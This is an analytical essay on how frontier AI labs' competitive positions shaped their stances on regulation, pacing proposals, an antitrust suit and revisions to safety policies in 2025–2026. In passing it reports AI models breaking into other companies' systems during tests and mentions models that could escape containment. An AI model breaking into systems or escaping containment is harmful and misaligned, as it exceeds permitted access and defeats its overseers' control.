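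| Lab | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE | EU code | Paris Call | Political money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ambivalent | Supported both | Signed | Signed | $40m to a group that wants stricter rules |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted alternatives to SB 53; supported the softened RAISE Act | Signed | Signed | Its president and his wife gave $25m to a group that wants lighter rules |
| Google | Opposed | – | Signed | Did not sign | Gave to groups active in California |
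| Meta | Opposed | – | Refused | Did not sign | $65m for state races, less $25m refunded |
| SpaceXAI | Musk supported it | – | Safety chapter only | Did not sign | Musk spent over $445m on the elections as a whole |
| Mistral | – | – | Signed | Signed | – |
| Cohere | – | – | Signed | Signed | – |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI | – | – | Did not sign | Did not sign | – |

Leaders do not generally seem to want rules to hold back their rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while the founder of a newer lab backed it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. The leaders all signed the EU's code, but so did the challengers Mistral and Cohere.

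Business model is a better guide to who signed the Paris Call. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, which make their money mainly by selling AI, all signed. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which have large advertising businesses or social networks, did not. A company that sells AI to banks and governments gains more from looking trustworthy, while a company that owns a social network has more reason to resist rules on copyright and data.

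A lab's home country matters too, since Mistral and Cohere signed alongside their own governments and no Chinese lab signed either document. But it doesn't explain why American labs disagree. With so few labs, these patterns are only suggestive, and executives' differing beliefs could explain some of them. Voluntary promises are also easy to make, so positions on binding laws are more revealing.

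### The capture charge and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He compared a proposed AI regulator to the DMV, the American agency that licenses drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent tests, and that a ten-person startup could not hire the staff to deal with complicated rules. Miller compared this to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers could never enter the market.

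Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. He pointed to the $500 million threshold in SB 53 and said Anthropic wants tougher tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would also leave challengers free to catch up.

A company with less than $500 million in revenue has basic duties under SB 53 if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so Amodei exaggerated when he wrote that the law completely exempts companies below its threshold. Those duties are light, however, and the civil penalties apply only to large developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are still poor examples of leaders using rules to hold back small rivals.

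Critics can still argue that the thresholds might fall. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and lawmakers might extend the rules after a disaster involving a small lab's model. Even an unchanged threshold will cover more companies as their revenue grows and compute gets cheaper. So far, though, lawmakers have moved towards exempting more firms. New York's original bill would have covered a startup that spent $150 million on training a large enough model, even if it had no revenue. The final version exempts that startup from the heavier duties.

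Anthropic's newer proposal is more open to the charge. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of all models above a compute threshold, and for government power to block the release of dangerous ones. His outline doesn't mention a revenue exemption. Such a rule works like a licence, and waiting for approval could cost a small lab more than the test itself. At its estimated spending rate, Reflection would use $300 million of compute during a two-month wait, although it could work on its next model in the meantime. A leading lab can keep selling its current model while it waits.

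The details of a law could greatly reduce this problem. Regulators could set a deadline for each test, use lighter tests for models behind the frontier, or make large developers pay, as New York does for its oversight office. Kahn also points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But restaurants compete mainly with others nearby, and a delay of a few months matters more to a lab whose model may soon be out of date.

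We can't infer Anthropic's motive from its support for regulation. A company might ask for compulsory tests because it fears AI or because it wants to burden its rivals. A leading lab might also want common rules because, as some race models predict, it would prefer to be careful if its rivals had to be careful too.

### When a rule hits the leader first

Anthropic's experience shows that government power over releases can hurt a leading lab. On 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality on a shared cloud service, so it turned both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* describes the order as the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

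Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the capability that worried the government. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order because it took the best models away from defenders. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia, and the models returned on 1 July.

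Z.AI, a challenger, benefited immediately. It launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic turned its models off, and used the ban to argue that customers could not rely on American AI. Z.AI's shares rose 33%.

A rule that depends on what a model can do will usually affect the leader first, because the leader's model is the first to reach the capabilities the rule covers. A challenger that reaches the same level months later can copy the safeguards that satisfied the government, or the government may have changed the rule by then. The order also worked because Anthropic had kept Fable 5's weights private, whereas no government could have recalled the open-weight GLM-5.2.

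## Who would gain from slowing frontier development

In 2026 the heads of the leading labs began calling for slower progress at the frontier, and some smaller companies objected that a slowdown would lock them out. The effect on challengers depends mainly on which labs have to slow down. A freeze on all labs would keep challengers behind, while a limit on the leaders alone would let challengers catch up.

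### What the labs proposed

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

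Anthropic's staff provided a little under half of the early signatures. According to a count that Zvi quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Staff at challengers, including Meta, Mistral and Thinking Machines, also signed, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

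Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI's growing role in AI research, along with the Hugging Face break-in, had made slower progress necessary. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators employee-like access.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
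3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Pacing would not stop all training. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, under the second step a developer would need to have a model certified before going further if the model could, for example, escape its usual containment.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the essay, but *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) shows that they wanted different things. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Hassabis linked the essay to his own plan for an industry body that would test models before release, and Musk wanted rivals to review one another's models.

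On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would cover only frontier companies. It would let regulators block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic had already delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January.

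### A six-month lag under three designs

Suppose a challenger is six months behind a leader and both normally progress at the same rate. The table shows how different kinds of slowdown would change the gap, measured in months of normal progress.

| Design | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 18 months | When the challenger reaches the leader's starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 6 | 6 | Month 6 |
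| Everyone freezes for a year, then resumes | 6 | 6 | Month 18 |
| Everyone moves at half speed | 6 | 6 | Month 12 |
| A law holds whoever is in front to half speed | 0 | 0 | Month 6 |
| Leaders agree to half speed and the challenger stays outside | 0 | Challenger ahead by 3 | Month 6 |

A freeze preserves the capability gap, but the challenger reaches the leader's current level a year later. A limit on the leader alone closes the gap in 12 months, because the challenger gains half a month every month. This is close to the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the follower continues at full speed until it catches up.

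A voluntary pact limits only the companies that join it. A challenger that joins and slows to half speed stays behind, while one that stays outside catches up in a year and then takes the lead. The leaders would probably abandon the pact before then, or ask a government to impose it on everyone.

These figures hold only if the challenger's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. But challengers copy the leaders' methods and distil their models, so they would probably slow down too if there were less to copy. If the challenger's speed fell to three-quarters of normal, it would need 24 months to catch up instead of 12.

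Actual delays have also been much shorter than a year. Anthropic's six-week delay would shorten a six-month lag to about four and a half months if rivals gained the full six weeks. The effect is probably smaller because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### The challengers' objections

David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and estimates that its model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Bellamy argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. For example, a one-year freeze would extend the institute's wait to reach the leaders' current level from six months to 18.

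Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told NPR that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. The AI company Perplexity said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

Bellamy's objection does not apply to a limit on the leaders alone. Frosst's objection does apply to part of Amodei's proposal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the September essay also asked companies to set voluntary standards together while they waited for a law. If Cohere had no say in those standards, it might later have to meet rules its larger rivals wrote.

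Perplexity's point is about Anthropic's motive. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing, so it did have something to protect. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company's self-imposed limits become an advantage once the state extends them to its rivals. Here those rivals would mainly be OpenAI and Google, which were close enough to overtake Anthropic.

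### Does pacing hurt the leaders?

In August Amodei claimed the opposite, that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers, including open-weights". He was referring to Anthropic's preferred version, which would slow development of the very best models without limiting trailing labs. The example supports his claim for that version, but not for a freeze or for a pact that challengers join.

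The September essay is harder to reconcile with it. Amodei wrote there that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all the leaders slow down together, none of them loses ground to the others, but they all lose ground to the challengers unless the challengers slow down too.

The law Amodei proposed in November is closer to the August claim because it exempts smaller companies. It would still apply to a challenger that reached the frontier, which could therefore catch up but would then have to slow down too. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, fears that leaders would write such rules and then use them to keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Whether the rules kept newcomers out would depend on what they had to do to comply.

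### Customers, capital and unreleased models

Challengers that caught up in capability during a freeze wouldn't necessarily catch up in sales. Customers switch most often around major releases, so a freeze would give them fewer reasons to leave a leader. But the leader also couldn't respond to a cheaper rival by releasing a better model, and more customers might start choosing on price.

A freeze would be hardest on labs that need to raise money soon. At its estimated spending rate, Reflection would pay $1.8 billion for compute in a year, unless it could cancel its contracts or use the chips for something else. Anthropic could draw on the cash from its share sale. A startup would also find it harder to attract investors without a better model to show them.

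The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slowing development would let the leaders cut their spending without fear that more aggressive competitors would overtake them. That is a reasonable concern about an industry-wide freeze, but a limit on the leaders alone would leave those competitors free to catch up. Anthropic also can't easily get out of most of its large compute contracts, so it might save little at first.

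Even a limit on the leaders could make it harder for some challengers to raise money. Investors who put billions into a lab with no product may hope that it will overtake the leaders, and the limit would make a large lead harder to build. A lab that sells cheap or specialised models would lose less.

It is hard to infer what investors expect from Anthropic's share price. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the company's prospectus as warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Yet the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

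A slowdown could help challengers much less than it appears to if leaders keep developing models without releasing them. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If a leader kept developing at full speed but released every model six months late, a challenger six months behind would appear level with it. The challenger might win customers, but the leader would still be six months ahead and could use its unreleased models for research.

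Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to limit this internal use. Anthropic has set itself a shorter wait of 14 days, with an exception for safety work. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check when it planned to start a training run or when it actually started. The newsletter still accepts that the delay was real, because Anthropic also disclosed it in the October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check these dates if their agreements gave them access to the records.

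### The antitrust suit and the waiver

A company can usually slow down on its own, but an agreement between rivals to do so may break antitrust law, which restricts deals that reduce competition. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

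The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the employees' letter in July, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They object to rivals agreeing among themselves, not to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

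The leaders' public support for an essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement to slow development. Their statements set no common speed or date, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A detailed pact would carry more legal risk, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that safety justified its ban on competitive bidding among members.

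Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in the September essay, asked the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law to begin giving people confidence in its safety.

The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. OpenAI can give evaluators access without any agreement with Anthropic. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as covering talks about joint limits on the pace of development, which carry much more legal risk.

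Some experts warn of the danger to competition, while others look for lawful ways to cooperate. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that powerful companies could lock out smaller rivals until they had to sell themselves or close. Miller sets out four ways to coordinate on safety, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats the legal risk as something labs can reduce.

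The terms of a waiver would matter to challengers as much as whether the government granted one. A waiver could let the leaders share information about dangerous behaviour while forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or release dates. It could also give smaller labs a place in the talks. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would reduce the need for a waiver, because Congress, rather than the companies, would set the limits.

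### Chinese labs outside an agreement

Amodei wrote in his second essay that American frontier labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If the American labs halved their pace and the Chinese labs kept theirs, that lead would disappear in 12 to 24 months. That gives the leaders a reason to keep any slowdown short, or to look for ways to slow Chinese labs too.

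Amodei proposes combining pacing with chip controls and action against distillation. These added measures would cancel much of the benefit that pacing offers Chinese challengers. If leaders moved at half speed and the controls cut a Chinese lab to 60% of its normal speed, the lab would need five years to close a six-month gap. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so Amodei's claim that pacing helps open weights applies mainly to developers outside China.

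American challengers have their own reason to worry about China. If the United States froze development at all its labs, China's Moonshot and DeepSeek could take customers from Meta and Reflection well before they overtook Anthropic. A limit on the leaders alone would leave Meta and Reflection free to respond.

Chinese labs also have little reason to join a slowdown that aims to keep them behind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. This suggests sharing evidence of danger with China could matter more than export controls, though fewer chips would still limit how fast Chinese labs could go.

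Chinese state media rejected Amodei's plan. China Daily compared it to a club whose founders wrote the membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware). President Trump also opposed a slowdown, writing that only China was happy about the idea. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, instead proposed that the US and China negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models.

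Such a deal would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles under the Cold War arms treaties, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. Amodei therefore wanted any agreement with China to be either fully verifiable or so limited that cheating could not threaten a country's survival. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by the end of November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

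## How labs behaved when their position changed

Anthropic and Mistral differ in country, business model and founders as well as in competitive position. Following one lab as it gains or loses ground mostly removes those other differences. If trailing makes labs less careful, a lab should become less careful when it falls behind and more careful once it is ahead.

Other things also change while a lab's position changes. Models become more capable, so a promise that was easy to keep in 2023 may be hard to keep in 2026. Governments change what they ask for. Even a lab's culture is only roughly constant. Anthropic grew from a few hundred people to about 2,500 in the two years to late 2025, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026). It had 5,300 employees when it listed its shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If labs in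 different positions changed in the same way at about the same time, something other than position was probably responsible.

### Anthropic's early view of the frontier

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed powerful AI was coming whatever they did, and that labs that cared about safety therefore had to be at the frontier. Their reasoning left open whether Anthropic should push the frontier forward or stay just behind it.

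Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it before ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company kept Claude for safety research and began offering it once public models had nearly caught up. The delay may not have slowed anyone else. One commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

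Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, ended this restraint. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes the critics' complaint that Anthropic's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then released models that Anthropic itself described as advancing the frontier. Much of the evidence is people's memories of private conversations, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic changed its policy or never had the one they remember. Anthropic was still far behind OpenAI in revenue when it released Claude 3 Opus.

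### What Anthropic promised, and what it dropped

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what a model could do. ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place, it would pause.

| Version | Main changes | Valuation around that time |
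|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready, and to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 | About $4bn |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the pause; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three | – |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | $61.5bn (OpenAI $300bn) |
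| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pause; added regular risk reports and public safety goals | $380bn (OpenAI $840bn) |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Clarified that Anthropic could still choose to pause; let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | $965bn (OpenAI $852bn) |

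Some of the early changes were practical. After the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It argued that a longer interval between rounds would prevent rushed work.

The changes in spring 2025 are harder to separate from competition. In May, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 as fully as it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Earlier that month, just before it first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had also made the standard easier by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. Its reason was sensible: a weapon-maker is more likely to get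 round a public model's safeguards than to steal the model with an employee's help.

Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping the pause:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- The highest levels might need safeguards that no company could build alone, such as security against the most capable governments' hackers.

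GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. Anthropic did, however, give up a promise about future models. The new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff first had access to Claude Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, but the company was loosening its promises as its models approached the levels at which those promises would become burdensome.

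People still dispute whether Anthropic broke its word. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises. A lab's policy writers may change even if its founders stay.

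The public goals that replaced the pause have had some effect, though missing one would not stop a release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological safeguards, almost three months early.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets the policy's history beside the company's valuation, without claiming that one caused the other. Because the valuation rose throughout, any late policy change would coincide with a high valuation. Anthropic's valuation relative to OpenAI's is a more useful measure of its position. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, investors valued it at less than half as much as OpenAI. Its valuation passed OpenAI's three months later, on 28 May, when it raised $65 billion and reported run-rate revenue of $47 billion, according to Gulf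 News' *Backed by elite VCs, Anthropic races toward Wall Street*.

### A promise to wait only while ahead

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has made some of its duties depend on its position. The July 2026 version applies these duties to "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic describes two situations in which it would delay such a model:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
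- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It will then wait until its own are at least as good.

If a careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. This resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken.

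Anthropic may already have reached the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that the company's securities filing of 10 November treated the threshold as reached. OpenAI's best model was only about three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index that month, so Anthropic could hardly have shown that it had no close rival. The first promise therefore probably didn't require the six-week training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November.

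Anthropic had shareholders to consider when it paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports both the pause and a fall in the company's market value from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion. Future delays may meet more resistance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of the company's shares.

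### Stricter requests to government

Anthropic asked government for stricter rules as it grew. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, the company feared that early laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. In 2025 it supported disclosure laws. In June 2026, the month after it passed OpenAI, it called for compulsory tests covering cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks.

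The timing of the last request fits both the charge that leaders use rules to protect themselves and Amodei's explanation that Mythos had proved the danger was real. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 is better evidence about motive, because it came in 2025, when the company was well behind OpenAI.

Anthropic has not always asked for more regulation since taking the lead, either. In October 2026, critics objected to the company's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden much state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

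### The "race to the top"

Amodei bases his case for being at the frontier on what he calls a race to the top, in which a lab shows that a precaution is practical and rivals copy it because they want the same staff, customers and public approval. For example, when researchers choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few researchers have done so.

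On this argument, a leader has more influence than a follower, although Amodei thinks a follower has some. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The argument can justify almost any compromise that keeps Anthropic in front, since staying in front preserves its influence. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the company for saying in autumn 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place", a position far from its restraint in 2022.

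Anthropic's main evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own. Dubach replies that all three companies may have been responding to the same regulatory pressure. The dates are consistent with both explanations. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, a month after the first international AI safety summit, for which the British government had asked labs to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and days before the Seoul summit.

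Access for outside evaluators is a better test, because Anthropic offered it before any law required it. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on the day Amodei's essay appeared. The Hugging Face break-in had also put OpenAI under pressure, but the speed of Altman's response suggests that Anthropic's example influenced him.

Dubach also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a more serious competitor. The evaluator agreements are evidence against this, because OpenAI copied Anthropic's practice after Anthropic had overtaken it. But labs may also copy one another in loosening precautions. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic made its own strictest safeguards depend on rivals.

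### Google after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but gave the public only limited access. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and within weeks the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google opened a chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

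Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google staff had judged Bard not ready to launch and that the head of their team had overruled them. She replied that the decision was not hers alone and that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

Google also began to publish less. Its researchers had published the transformer design in 2017. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 the company told its AI researchers to share papers only after it had turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported that by April 2025 Google DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months.

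These changes fit the claim that falling behind makes a lab less careful and more secretive. But Google also wrote its first frontier safety framework while it was catching up, so it added formal precautions as it sped up its releases.

Google did not slow down again when it regained the lead. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was strong enough that OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025). In autumn 2026 Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Google had time to wait in 2021 because it had no popular rival, but by 2025 a competitor could overtake it within weeks.

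Google was also slower than its rivals to disclose that its models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google was trailing on capability when it disclosed, but so was Meta.

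### OpenAI as its lead narrowed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after training it, and spent much of that time on testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, where it had once given them months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The comparison is a little unfair, because a lab that releases six models a year and tests each for a month does as much testing as one that spends six months on a single model. But shorter tests could still miss a dangerous ability that takes months to find.

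That month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and added the competitor clause to its safety framework. DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 had recently narrowed OpenAI's lead in capability, although it was still far ahead in users. Several race models predict this behavior from a leader with a close follower.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 does not fit the same pattern, because it accepted delays just after losing the lead. Anthropic passed it on valuation and reported revenue in May. In August OpenAI paused some training because of its upcoming model's hacking ability, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) says the model did poorly in safety evaluations. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared about seven weeks later.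 The Hugging Face break-in in July is a more likely reason for the delays than OpenAI's market position, since another incident could have brought lawsuits and new laws.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Elon Musk has spent more than a decade trying to build a counterweight to whichever lab was ahead. Zou's *xAI* traces this to his fear that Google would control advanced AI, which led him to help found OpenAI in 2015 as an open, safety-minded alternative. By 2017 he thought OpenAI was falling behind Google and proposed making it part of Tesla. OpenAI's other leaders refused, and he left the board in 2018.

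In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked all labs to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. He founded xAI that July, presenting it as a more transparent and safety-minded challenger. xAI released its first Grok model in November, reportedly after four months of work, and advertised that it had fewer safeguards than its rivals. It released the model's weights in March 2024, which fits its promise of transparency better than its promise of safety.

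The lab later came close to the leaders at least twice, with Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.6 in August 2026, but did not clearly become more careful. It published Grok 4's system card late, and its safety grade fell to an F after the merger with SpaceX gave it far more money.

xAI started with few safeguards, so its history can't show whether falling behind makes a careful lab careless. But it is evidence against the idea that labs become careful once they catch up or have enough money.

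### Changes before and after each shift

| Lab | What changed | When | Relation to the shift in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began releasing models that advanced the frontier | March 2024 | Two years before it passed OpenAI on valuation |
| Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause | February 2026 | Three months before |
| Anthropic | Kept Mythos-class models from general release | February to June 2026 | Began before, ended after |
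| Anthropic | Asked for compulsory tests and power to block releases | June 2026 | After |
| Anthropic | Let in outside evaluators and delayed a training run | October and November 2026 | After |
| Google | Released a chatbot quickly and restricted publication | February and March 2023 | After ChatGPT overtook it |
| Google | Held some papers back for six months | By April 2025 | Before it returned to the front |
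| OpenAI | Shortened tests and added a competitor clause | By April 2025 | As its lead narrowed, before Anthropic passed it |
| OpenAI | Paused some training and halted a release | August and September 2026 | After Anthropic passed it |
| xAI | Launched Grok with few safeguards | November 2023 | A challenger from the start |
| SpaceXAI | Received a lower safety grade | July 2026 | After the merger, before Grok 4.6 |

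Google's rush in 2023 is the clearest case of a lab becoming less careful after falling behind. Anthropic's record partly fits this pattern, because the company dropped its main promise while behind on valuation and took several costly precautions once it was ahead.

Anthropic held back Mythos when it was ahead on capability but behind on valuation, so whether the case supports the claim depends on which measure we use. According to thezvi, Amodei told Calvin that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. OpenAI's delays in 2026 and xAI's record near the front fit the claim poorly. Meta's move to closed models is a weaker test, because it concerned sales more than safety.

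Labs in different positions also made several changes at about the same time. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025 while leading on revenue, and Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026 while trailing. Outside reviewers judged that in April 2026 Google had in effect dropped its promises to pause. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were by then suggesting that no company could slow down alone. Later in 2026, after models had broken into real companies, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays.

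The distance to the nearest rival explains more of these cases than a lab's rank does. Google could withhold LaMDA in 2021 and OpenAI could spend months on GPT-4 because nobody was close behind them. Once several labs were close together, leaders and challengers both hurried. The main exception is the delays of autumn 2026, which followed a summer of serious incidents even though the race was as close as ever.
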